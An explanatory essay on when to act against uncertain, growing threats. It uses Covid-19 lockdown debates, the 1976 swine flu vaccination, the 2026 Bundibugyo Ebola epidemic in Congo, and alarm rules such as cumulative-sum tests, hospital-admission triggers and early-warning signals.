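The harms of lockdown are harder to count than deaths from Covid. Simmons reports in *The Covid inquiry asked the wrong questions of Neil Ferguson* that Mark Woolhouse, a modeller at Edinburgh University, told the Inquiry that lockdown was disproportionate, unsustainable and less effective than its supporters claimed.

Wood and Wit cite a review of health in England which implies that the UK population lost at least nine million years of life through the rise in inequality of life expectancy after the 2008 financial crisis. The corresponding estimate for a Covid-19 epidemic with minimal measures was about three million. They do not claim that the lockdowns will lead to a loss of nine million years, and the comparison is obviously weakened by the fact that an epidemic that filled the hospitals would have damaged the economy too. C should include only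 the extra damage from the measures. But if that damage lasts for decades, the premise that people can reverse early action is false in an important respect, even if all the measures are lifted.

Governments can also make a measure hard to reverse by failing to plan its end. The Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had a strategy for leaving lockdown when they entered it. Quillette's *Risk, Uncertainty, and COVID-19 Strategies*, an essay from spring 2020, proposed that when a threat could be disastrous and little is known about it, governments should take drastic measures for a very short period, perhaps two weeks, while they collect specific data and announce when they expect answers. The essay is an opinion piece and doesn't test this rule. Two weeks was probably too short, since Covid-19 measures took at least nine days even to affect case counts. But a fixed review date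 does bring a measure closer to the version in the decision example that officials can cancel easily.

### The argument from ruin

Some people defend early action without estimating p. On 26 January 2020, with only about 2,000 cases confirmed worldwide, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb published a short note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They argued that modern travel lets a new virus spread much further than past outbreaks would suggest, and that early estimates of its spread are unreliable. They concluded that governments should restrict travel at once and accept some losses, because failing to do so would eventually mean losing everything, in this pandemic or a later one.

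The theory behind the note is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Taleb, Read and colleagues, including Norman and Bar-Yam. The paper distinguishes ordinary harm from ruin, a loss from which the whole system can never recover, such as human extinction. A gambler can keep playing after losing half his money but not after losing all of it.

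Taleb and colleagues argue first that small risks of ruin add up. If each risk carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 risks and 95 percent after 30,000, and it approaches certainty as the risks continue. A policy of accepting every risk that seems small can therefore be fatal. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. In the decision example, this makes L infinite, so acting now is right for any finite C and any p above zero.

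This is why they do not accept a clean record as reassurance. Direct evidence of ruin comes too late to prevent it, so they would decide by looking at whether harm can spread through the whole system.

In the early 2000s, Cass Sunstein pressed the well-known objection that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid both acting and not acting. Closing borders might cause shortages, political collapse or war, and nobody can show that these have no chance of leading to ruin. If ruin is infinitely bad, then closing the borders and leaving them open both have infinite expected harm. To choose between them, officials still have to estimate how likely each is to end in ruin.

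Taleb and colleagues expected critics to say that their principle would cause paralysis. They answer that it applies only to harm that spreads and cannot be reversed, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis should govern everything else. This removes many of the conflicts. A temporary travel restriction seems much less likely to end civilisation than an unknown virus does, but that is a judgement about likelihood. They make another when they treat some natural risks as having "practically" zero probability because the Earth has survived them for billions of years. If people may ignore some tiny probabilities, they need a way to decide which ones.

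The argument from repetition is stronger, but it depends on the risk staying the same each time. If the chance of ruin starts at one in 10,000 and halves with each new exposure, the total never exceeds one in 5,000. So the argument supports reducing each successive risk, for example by improving surveillance after every outbreak, at least as well as it supports avoiding all of them.

Covid-19 was also not a case of ruin in the paper's sense. Knock and colleagues estimated that about 1 percent of infected people died at the start of England's first wave. That harm is very large but finite, so a decision has to take account of p and C. Nobody knew the fatality rate in January 2020, and the note's advice to act early on an unknown virus was reasonable on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, since travel restrictions would do much less harm than a severe pandemic.

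### How much evidence is enough

By mid-March 2020 the dispute was about far more disruptive measures. On 17 March the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in the online publication STAT that governments were making enormous decisions without reliable data, and that the response might become a "fiasco". Testing had missed an unknown number of mild infections. He estimated from the few deaths aboard the Diamond Princess cruise ship that the fatality rate in the United States could reasonably be anywhere from 0.05 to 1 percent. He called for tests on random samples of the population, and feared that long lockdowns would do more harm than the virus.

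Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied in STAT the next day that people knew enough to act, though he agreed that better data were needed. The strain on hospitals depends on the number of severe cases. If there are ten times as many infections as the records show, but each is a tenth as likely to become severe, hospitals receive the same number of patients. Wuhan and northern Italy had already shown how large that number could become.

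The share of people already infected, which Ioannidis wanted measured, still mattered for what would happen later. If a large part of the population had already caught a mild virus, the epidemic would soon run out of people to infect. Knock and colleagues later found that England had not been close to that point. By early December 2020, after two waves, the share who had ever been infected ranged from about 8 percent in the South West to 22 percent in London. Waiting for the surveys would have been dangerous, as Lipsitch argued, but Ioannidis was right to ask for them because governments would have learned from them how long their measures needed to continue.

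The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (2020) that officials who restrict people's basic freedoms need good evidence that the restrictions are justified, and stronger evidence for more severe restrictions. In their view, the projections that leaders relied on did not meet this standard, and leaders knew too little about whether lockdowns worked or how much damage they would do.

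Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White replied to Winsberg and colleagues in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021). They argued that their opponents' factual claims were not well enough supported, including the claims that epidemiologists' estimates were biased, that evidence for lockdowns was lacking and that lockdowns did more harm than good. They concluded that Winsberg and colleagues had not made their case, but left open whether lockdowns were justified.

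Part of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Winsberg and colleagues put it on the government that wants to restrict people, while Taleb and colleagues put it on anyone whose activity might cause ruin. In a growing epidemic, this choice alone can determine whether the government acts, because neither side can meet a demanding standard of proof in time. The decision formula has no burden of proof, but C can include concern for liberty. A government that values liberty highly would then need a higher p or a larger L before it acted, but it wouldn't have to wait for proof.

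### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories found a swine virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. About a dozen other soldiers had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested it had infected around 200 more. The virus had clearly spread between people, few Americans under 50 had immunity, and vaccine takes months to make. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country.

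The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination began on 1 October anyway, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. The government stopped the programme in December. Later studies estimated about one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in total. The vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed this harm in a real pandemic, but it had no benefit in 1976.

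The outcome alone does not prove that the March decision was wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), the official review by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, reports that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2 to 20 percent. Nobody gave Ford such a range. In the decision example, the limit on C is 0.06L at 2 percent and 0.75L at 20 percent, so the experts' disagreement could easily have changed the answer.

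Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized officials for treating the manufacture and injection of the vaccine as a single decision. Manufacturing had to start early to produce enough doses in time, and it was easy to reverse because the government could leave unused vaccine in storage. Injecting healthy people was irreversible, and by October six more months had passed, including the southern hemisphere's winter, without a single outbreak. Russell Alexander, a member of the CDC's advisory committee, had asked in March what evidence would make officials stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but they never specified any.

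Stockpiling was also risky, because officials feared that influenza would cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Immunity then takes about two weeks to develop, so a fast pandemic could have killed many people before the vaccine protected them. Officials could have reduced this danger by sending doses to the states in advance and starting injections at the first confirmed outbreak outside Fort Dix.

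## The 2026 Ebola epidemic in Congo as a test

Unlike the swine flu virus of 1976, the Ebola virus that laboratories identified in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026 kept spreading. By 29 November the country had 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to WHO figures in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–16 was larger, as Xinhua's *WHO urges coordinated action as Ebola poses regional threat in Africa* (2026) reports. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Researchers and officials published estimates, scenarios and risk ratings from the first week, so their work can be compared with what happened.

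### 336 suspected cases

Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May. By the next day, the authorities had recorded 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths. Researchers from Imperial College London, WHO and regional health authorities estimated that there were actually 400 to 800 cases, and possibly more than 1,000 (*Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC*, Imperial College London, 2026).

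They used two independent methods. One divides the number of exported cases by the chance that any one case is detected abroad, as the 2020 estimate for Wuhan did. Doctors in Kampala, Uganda's capital, had diagnosed two patients who had travelled from the Congolese province of Ituri. About 1,871 people a day cross into Uganda from the Ituri side, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*. The researchers estimated 235 to 470 cases, depending on how much time they allowed for a case to travel and be detected. At those totals, each case had a chance of between 1 in 235 and 1 in 118 of being detected in Uganda.

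Both patients had gone to Uganda for treatment. If people with Ebola are more likely than their neighbours to make that journey, the estimate is too high. Short visits make it too low, because someone who spends a day in Uganda is unlikely to fall ill and receive a diagnosis there. Most trips across this border are brief, so Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026) adapted the method in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*.

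The other method works backward from the 88 deaths, using the fatality rate and the time from symptoms to death in earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. WHO puts average fatality at around 40 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *WHO says Ebola risk high regionally, low worldwide* (2026). Scientific American reports that a later version of the study used a delay of 11.37 days. With those figures, 88 deaths imply that about 220 people had fallen ill by 11 days earlier. If cases had since doubled every two weeks, the total would be about 390, or about 680 if they had doubled every week. The researchers' own estimates ranged from 400 to more than 1,000, depending on the growth rate they assumed.

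The day after the estimate appeared, Congo's health minister reported 543 probable cases, which health workers had found by searching communities. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation for 20 May and got 400 to 900 cases, compared with 516 suspected cases. The official count had risen into the estimated range within days, which supports the claim that surveillance had been missing people but does not prove it, because the early symptoms resemble those of malaria and some suspected patients may not have had Ebola. Nobody knows the true number for 16 May. Epistorm (2026), a modelling group led by Northeastern University, estimated 773 cases in Ituri, with a 90 percent range from 237 to 1,811. The low end of that range is below the number of suspected cases.

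The undercount appeared much worse by June, but the May and June estimates were measured against different case counts. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) describes an estimate by the modelling consortium Epiforecasts of 2,321 to 8,011 infections by 13 June, or 3.0 to 10.2 times the 782 confirmed cases. Imperial's May estimate was only 1.2 to 2.4 times the number of suspected cases, but it would have been 50 to 100 times the eight cases that laboratories had confirmed from the first 13 samples.

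### From doubling to a plateau

Confirmed cases rose from 51 on 20 May to 515 on 6 June, a doubling time of five days. Much of that rise probably came from laboratories testing people already suspected of having Ebola, since there were almost 600 suspected cases at the start of the period. The counts after 6 June are a better guide to growth. Most of them come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) and its later updates. The rest come from press reports of official figures, including *WHO says global Ebola risk remains low despite rising cases in Africa* (相, 2026) and The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Deaths Pass 6,000 as Cases Climb* (2026).

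| Date | Confirmed cases in Congo | New cases a week since the previous date | Doubling time of the total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | | | WHO |
| 24 June | 1,094 | 225 | 17 days | 相 |
| 15 July | 2,124 | 343 | 22 days | WHO |
| 12 August | 4,665 | 635 | 25 days | WHO |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 563 | 49 days | WHO |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 496 | 72 days | The Rio Times |
| 20 October | 9,704 | 470 | 90 days | Xinhua |
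| 17 November | 11,613 | 477 | 108 days | WHO |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 439 | 132 days | Infokava |

Congo's total was 515 cases on 6 June. A forecast based on a steady 17-day doubling time would have put it at about 23,000 by 7 September, more than three times the number confirmed by then. Assuming that the total would stay near 515 would have given a figure too low by a factor of 13.

The longer doubling times since September do not mean the epidemic is shrinking. When roughly the same number of people fall ill every week, the total number of cases takes longer and longer to double, even though R stays at about 1. WHO reported on 6 October that weekly cases had gone from 475 to 487 over three weeks.

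In the row for 12 August, the total rose by an average of 635 cases a week, but the highest weekly count WHO reported up to 9 August was 579. The total probably includes older cases that officials added late. If so, growth that month was slower than it looks.

Changes in detection could have distorted the trend further. *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) reported an August estimate by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) that health workers were finding only 30 to 40 percent of cases. The Epiforecasts range for June implies that they were finding 10 to 34 percent that month. Confirmed cases rose sevenfold between 13 June and 22 August. If detection improved from 20 to 35 percent over that period, the true total rose only about fourfold.

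The ratio of deaths to confirmed cases was also misleadingly low in June. It was 18 percent on 6 June, 39 percent on 15 July and 49 percent in November. Cases were doubling every 17 days, and deaths lagged cases by 11 days. The usual correction for this lag raises the June figure only to about 28 percent, so slow confirmation of deaths probably lowered it too. Epiforecasts gave a range of 28 to 61 percent on 13 June, which includes the November figure.

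Officials disagreed about the slowdown while it was happening. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published on 28 August, expressed grave concern at "continuing rapid growth", although growth was already slowing. In September Congo's health minister claimed the outbreak was under control. WHO and Africa CDC disputed this, according to IFLScience's *Record-Breaking Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak "Still Serious" And Not Fully Controlled* (2026). Officials had also been saying the epidemic was past its peak, and the weekly figures suggest they were right. But the outbreak is hard to describe as under control, because about 4,500 more people had confirmed infections between 23 September and 29 November.

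The national total can also hold steady while infections fall in one province and rise in another. The Standard's *WHO warns Ebola is outpacing response* reports that in October infections were falling in Ituri and rising in neighbouring North Kivu. Novo Jornal's *RDC* reports that by late November Ituri had 67 percent of all confirmed cases so far but only 41 percent of new ones, while North Kivu had 55 percent of new ones. If new cases in North Kivu doubled while those in Ituri halved, the national weekly figure would rise by about a third.

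The plateau may also partly reflect how many cases health workers could find. The Rio Times reports that Médecins Sans Frontières said in November that only 9 percent of the patients it treated in Ituri had been listed as contacts. According to WHO, 452 of the 720 deaths recorded in the three weeks to 17 November happened outside treatment centres. Because so many infections were found late, the flat case count is only moderate evidence that transmission was flat.

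### The CDC's June scenarios

On 5 June the US CDC published *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026). The model begins with one infected person, who infects a random number of others, each of whom does the same. The researchers kept only simulations that matched an assumed number of deaths by 24 May, and ran those forward to 22 August under different levels of isolation. In the simulations, isolation began an average of two days after symptoms appeared, and isolated patients infected nobody.

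The CDC had to assume the number of deaths because the official record was so unclear. On 24 May Congo had 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones. The main results assume 50:

| Share of patients isolated | Approximate R | Chance of at least 20,000 cases | Chance of at least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1% | 3% |

(The values of R multiply the model's median of 2.51 by the share of patients not isolated, and ignore the two-day delay.)

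The 65 percent figure is the chance of 20,000 cases if health workers isolated only a fifth of patients and nobody took any other measures. It is not a forecast, because the CDC did not estimate how likely each level of isolation was. If the three levels in the table were equally likely, the chance of 20,000 cases would be 28 percent.

On 22 August, the last day of the projection, Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). The model also counts cases that no laboratory has confirmed, so the confirmed count may fit 70 percent isolation only because it leaves those out. If Africa CDC was right about detection, the true total was about 14,000 to 18,000. Only 6 percent of the simulations with 70 percent isolation reached 10,000 cases, while a fifth of those with 20 percent isolation ended between 10,000 and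 20,000.

The death toll also fits the high-isolation scenario poorly, since 90 percent of its simulations had fewer than 2,000 deaths. Health workers were probably not isolating 70 percent of patients within a couple of days of their first symptoms. Between late September and early October, 264 of 372 reported deaths still happened outside treatment centres, according to WHO.

If isolation was low and the true total was still under 20,000, the model may have assumed too much growth. ECDC had raised this possibility in a review on 17 June, noting that R was estimated at 1.37 (95 percent range 0.85 to 2.02) in an earlier outbreak of the same virus in Congo, and that the CDC had left out changes in people's behaviour. To stop growth, health workers would have to isolate about 60 percent of patients if R were 2.51, but only 27 percent if it were 1.37.

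The outcome cannot show which explanation is right because the response changed the epidemic that the scenarios described, as happened in West Africa in 2014. WHO and Africa CDC launched a plan on 5 June and asked for $518 million to fund it, health workers opened treatment centres, and families may have become more careful around the sick. The final count therefore cannot show how many cases the response prevented, or whether the 65 percent was a good estimate for the conditions it assumed.

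Mooring and colleagues also warned that with low isolation the outbreak could become the second largest Ebola epidemic in history within three months. That happened between mid-July and mid-August, when confirmed cases passed the total of about 3,400 from the previous second largest, the 2018–20 epidemic in the same part of Congo.

Their results also show why an early undercount can be dangerous. With 70 percent isolation, 6 percent of simulations reached 10,000 cases when 50 deaths were assumed by 24 May, compared with 42 percent when 200 were assumed. The researchers describe a higher starting number as roughly equivalent to a later start. An official who relied on the 10 confirmed deaths would have greatly overestimated the time available.

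### A low global rating

On 20 May, WHO rated the risk high for Congo, high for the surrounding region and low for the world. Within days it raised the rating for Congo to very high and left the other two unchanged, according to Večernji list's *WHO upozorava na povećan rizik širenja ebole u DR Kongu*. Republic World's *Risk of Ebola Spread Is High Regionally But Low Globally* reports that when WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, announced the first ratings, he said the epidemic was "much larger" than the number of cases found so far. WHO therefore did not base its low global rating on a low case count.

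On 24 June, when Congo had 1,094 cases, Tedros repeated WHO's assessment that the global risk was low. That appears to be the latest explicit statement of the rating, and it is unclear whether WHO kept it as the total rose elevenfold. On 18 November WHO decided that the epidemic was still a public health emergency of international concern, but that decision does not show whether the rating had changed, because WHO first declared the emergency in May, in the same week that it rated the global risk as low.

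So far, few people have caught the virus outside Congo. Novo Jornal lists 20 cases in Uganda, nine in Kenya and one each in Nigeria and France, not counting four patients evacuated to Europe for treatment. Congo has had more than 12,000 cases, about 400 for each one abroad. WHO declared Uganda's outbreak over in August. By mid-November, Kenya and Nigeria had no new cases and had started the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

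The danger abroad did not rise in step with Congo's total because it depends on how many people are infected at the time, and most people in the cumulative count have already recovered or died. In June, when Congo was confirming about 270 cases a week, ECDC estimated that one in every 26,000 air passengers from the affected area would be infected. At the highest weekly count in the August update, 579, the same calculation gives roughly one passenger in 12,000, if detection and travel patterns stayed the same. That is about twice the June estimate, while Congo's total had risen sixfold.

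The CDC made a similar distinction in the paper that contained its alarming scenarios. It said the scenarios did not change its assessment that the risk to the general US population was low. Even the much larger West African epidemic had led to only two infections within the United States, both in health workers who had cared for a patient.

WHO's risk ratings cannot be tested exactly because, like the IRAT scores for H5N1, they have no probability or time horizon attached. The small number of cases abroad is consistent with a sound global rating but does not prove it, and the high regional rating could still have been right even though no neighbouring country had a large outbreak.

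A change in where the virus was spreading could have made the low rating out of date. ECDC describes a study of air travel by researchers at Sorbonne University, who compared an outbreak confined to eastern Congo with several wider ones. Spread to Kampala raised the relative risk of importing the virus by up to about 120 times for northern Europe, and spread to Kinshasa raised it by about 80 times for western Europe. These multiples are probably too high, because the study measures risk by passenger numbers and ignores screening and travel restrictions. But the virus had already reached Kampala by mid-May. Uganda traced contacts intensively and cancelled mass gatherings, and its outbreak stopped at 20 cases. If those measures had failed, Europe could have faced a much higher risk within weeks, even if the number of cases in Congo had not changed.

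## Alarm rules that use the trend, and their false alarms

An official watching a low but growing count has to decide when to act. An alarm rule sets in advance the reading, or the change in readings, that will trigger action. Any such rule can trigger action too late or when nothing is wrong. With the same data, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

### Setting a threshold below the limit

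Suppose a city's hospitals can cope with 400 admissions a day, and new measures take 14 days to affect admissions. Admissions will grow by a factor of 2^(D/T) in the meantime, so the measures have to start when admissions reach

threshold = limit / 2^(D/T)

| Doubling time | Correct threshold | Admissions 14 days later if measures start at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 200 | 200 |
| 7 days | 100 | 400 |
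| 5 days | 57 | 696 |
| 4 days | 35 | 1,131 |
| 3 days | 16 | 2,540 |

A fixed threshold of 100 is right only if admissions double every seven days. If they double every four days, the alarm comes too late, and admissions reach almost three times what the hospitals can take. If they double every 14 days, the city acts two weeks earlier than it needs to.

The city can avoid this by acting when the time left before the limit is no longer than the response delay:

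T · log₂(limit / today's reading) ≤ D

At 50 admissions a day, three doublings remain. That leaves 21 days if admissions double every seven days, so the city can wait, but 12 days if they double every four, in which case the city is already late. But the city has to estimate the doubling time, T, from counts that also vary by chance.

### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test, a standard method for telling a real rise from chance variation. It adds up evidence from many days, so it can detect a rise even when no single day is remarkable.

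Suppose a clinic normally sees an average of 10 cases a day and wants to know if the average rises to 15. Each day's score is the logarithm of how much more probable that day's count would be with an average of 15 than with an average of 10. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a count of x scores

z = x · ln(15/10) − (15 − 10) = 0.405x − 5

Counts of 13 or more score above zero. The clinic keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

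total today = the larger of 0 and (total yesterday + z)

Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which could hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold h. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), false alarms will then be at least e^h days apart on average. To allow no more than one a year, the clinic can set h to ln 365, or 5.9.

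| Day | Cases | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.89 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.27 | 2.84 |
| 6 | 16 | 1.49 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 18 | 2.30 | 6.63 (alarm) |

The highest count here, 18, would not justify an alarm on its own, because chance produces a count of 18 or more about five times a year even when the average is still 10.

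*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the usual approximation for how long the test takes to notice a change:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information is the average score after the change, which here is 15 × 0.405 − 5, or about 1.08 a day. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to false statements in text from language models, explains the formula intuitively by treating the information as the average evidence each observation adds and the limit on false alarms as determining how much evidence the test needs. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 result that the cumulative-sum test has nearly the shortest worst-case delay among rules with the same limit on false alarms.

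Allowing one false alarm a year gives a delay of about 5.5 days (5.9/1.08), and allowing one every ten years gives a delay of about 7.6 days. Cutting false alarms tenfold therefore delays the alarm by about two more days. If the danger behind the rise doubles every four days, it will be about 45 percent larger at the later alarm than at the earlier one.

For comparison, a clinic that sounded the alarm whenever a single day's count reached 20 would have a false alarm about every 290 days and take eight days on average to notice the rise. Adding up evidence works modestly better in this case.

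The size of the change matters much more. If the average rose only from 10 to 12, the information would fall to 0.19 a day and the delay would grow to about a month. If a larger clinic's average rose from 100 to 150, one day's count would usually be enough.

The limit on false alarms also applies to each series of counts separately. A ministry that runs the test in 100 districts, with one false alarm a year in each, will get about two false alarms a week. To cut the national total to one a year, it would have to accept a delay of 9.7 days.

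The delay formula assumes that the average jumps to 15 and stays there. An epidemic grows gradually, so the counts provide little evidence at first and much more later. If the clinic's counts rose smoothly from 10, doubling every 20 days, a rule that allows one false alarm a year would raise the alarm on day 14, and a rule that allows one every ten years would raise it on day 15. A stricter rule can therefore add less delay during steady growth than the formula suggests.

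### Hospital admissions as a trigger

In 2020 the city of Austin, Texas, asked researchers when it should reimpose a Covid-19 lockdown. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, searched for the rule that would need the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of hospital beds at 1 percent or less. They recommended a lockdown whenever the seven-day average of hospital admissions passed 80 a day, with the threshold rising to 215 after September 2020.

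In 300 simulated epidemics, hospital patients never exceeded the city's 3,240 beds under this rule, which required 135 days of lockdown on average. A more cautious trigger of 50 admissions also protected the hospitals but added more than 150 days of lockdown. However, the simulations assumed that people at high risk could cut their exposure by 95 percent. At 80 percent, Duque and colleagues had to lower the first trigger to 30, lockdown lasted 346 days, and 0.7 percent of simulations still ran out of beds. The rule was designed only to protect hospitals, and about 2,900 people died in the average simulation even with the 95 percent reduction.

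A follow-up, *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021), compared rules based on different indicators. Intensive care capacity was now the tighter limit.

| Rule | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity | Median days of lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, four stages | 2.7% | 14 |
| Admissions, two stages | 1.7% | 65 |
| Share of intensive care beds in use (based on France's rule) | 38% | 39 |
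| New cases (Harvard proposal) | 0% | 42 |

The French-style rule did worse than the four-stage rule on both measures, probably because intensive care beds fill late in a wave. The comparison favours the Austin rules, though, since they were designed and tested with the same model.

When Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200 in October 2020, the researchers recommended lower triggers for the city's system. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. That is encouraging, but one winter is not enough to tell whether the rule or people's own caution prevented an overrun.

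Outbreak alarms elsewhere have much higher error rates. Singapore set a moderate alert for severe influenza at three cases a week that ended in intensive care or death, and a high alert at six. *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* reports that the system detected every sustained period of high activity from 2011 to 2017, but only 9 of its 29 moderate alerts and 4 of its 19 high alerts came before sustained activity.

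In northern Syria, the surveillance network raised an alert for several diseases when cases reached twice the average of the previous three weeks. Alhaffar, Abbara and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning and response systems in Syria*, tested alternatives on data from four districts in 2023. For severe respiratory infections, a threshold at the 90th percentile of past counts for the same week detected 75 percent of outbreaks and raised no alert in 90 percent of other periods. Lowering it to the 85th percentile gave a first alert 11 weeks before the peak instead of two, but the share of other periods without an alert fell to 69 percent. For acute jaundice, even the best rule detected only 29 percent of outbreaks. Alhaffar and colleagues did not score the doubling rule, so their results cannot show whether it was worse than these rules based on case levels. They also counted only confirmed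 alerts as outbreaks, so they could have left out outbreaks that the existing rule missed.

### The credit gap

Bank supervisors watch for trouble that builds over years, and their best-known indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. The OECD defines it as total credit to households and non-financial businesses, as a share of GDP, minus the long-term trend of that share. If credit is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 138 percent, the gap is 12 percentage points. The trend comes from a one-sided statistical filter, which uses only data up to the date in question.

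The economists Claudio Borio and Mathias Drehmann found that the gap was the best single indicator of coming banking crises among those they compared. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, then chose it as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. In later comparisons it still ranks among the best indicators, but generally not first, and several of the measures that beat it process the same credit figures differently.

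Critics also object that the gap is unreliable in real time, because the latest part of a trend is the hardest to estimate. The gap can also shrink during a long boom while people still owe just as much, because the trend catches up when credit stays high.

Even a good indicator will give many false alarms because crises are rare. They occur about once every 37 years, so about 8 percent of years fall within the three years before one. If, for illustration, the gap flagged two-thirds of those years and 20 percent of all others, fewer than one in four of its warnings would be right. Supervisors can accept that many false alarms if they respond by requiring a somewhat larger capital buffer, but not if they halt lending.

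Recent evaluations are favourable but limited. Oyungerel and Erdenebileg (2025), in *Technical Development of Countercyclical Capital Buffer Implementation in Mongolia's Banking Sector*, found that the gap was a strong predictor in Mongolian data from 2000 to 2024, though one country can have only a few crises in 25 years. Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025), in *Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps*, added credit forecasts to the calculation. This helped predict the early stages of credit booms, but forecast accuracy varied between countries.

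### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some systems, such as lakes and fisheries, can change abruptly once conditions pass a tipping point. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that many of these systems recover more slowly from small disturbances beforehand, and that this slowing can serve as a general warning sign.

In the simplest model, a disturbance fades at rate k per day. The correlation between one day's value and the next is e^(−k), and the variance is proportional to 1/k. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold, even if the average has hardly moved. An alarm based on rising correlation or variance could therefore reveal danger while the level still looks normal.

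Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often such signals are wrong. For each of three data sets, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then simulated 500 records from each model and checked whether they could use rising variance to tell the two kinds apart. They also tried a likelihood method, which directly compares how well the two models fit a record.

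| Data set | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms: variance | Same: likelihood | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: variance | Same: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance was little better than guessing for the water fleas and the glaciation. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case, because their models had exactly the kind of tipping point that the theory assumes. The test also favored their own method, because it compared the same two models that had produced the records.

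*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports similarly discouraging results for honey bee hives. It compares five hives that collapsed from mite infestation with five that survived, and scores each signal by the probability that it ranks a collapsing hive as more endangered than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and day-to-day correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A falling average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66, but ten hives are too few to show that even 0.66 is better than chance. In the paper's simulations, the slowing-down signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, much longer than a beekeeper could wait.

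*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for students practising mathematics. Almost 78 percent of those with early signals later had a major change in their scores, including many whose signals had looked like false alarms because they did not drop out. But the signal is slowing recovery, and a teacher could not tell from this signal alone whether a student was about to improve or give up.

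Theory gives further reasons for caution. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with several interacting parts, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which one system pushes another past its tipping point and only the first gives a warning. It also cautions that researchers can tune a signal to fit past collapses and still fail to predict the next one.

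### When the trend is worth using

A trend rule helps most when growth is fast relative to the response delay and the doubling time can change, because no fixed threshold then stays right for long. It also needs large enough counts. With an average of 10 cases a day and no growth, in one week out of 40 chance alone will raise the count at least 39 percent above the previous week's, which resembles a doubling time of 15 days or less. With 100 cases a day, the corresponding rise is only 11 percent.

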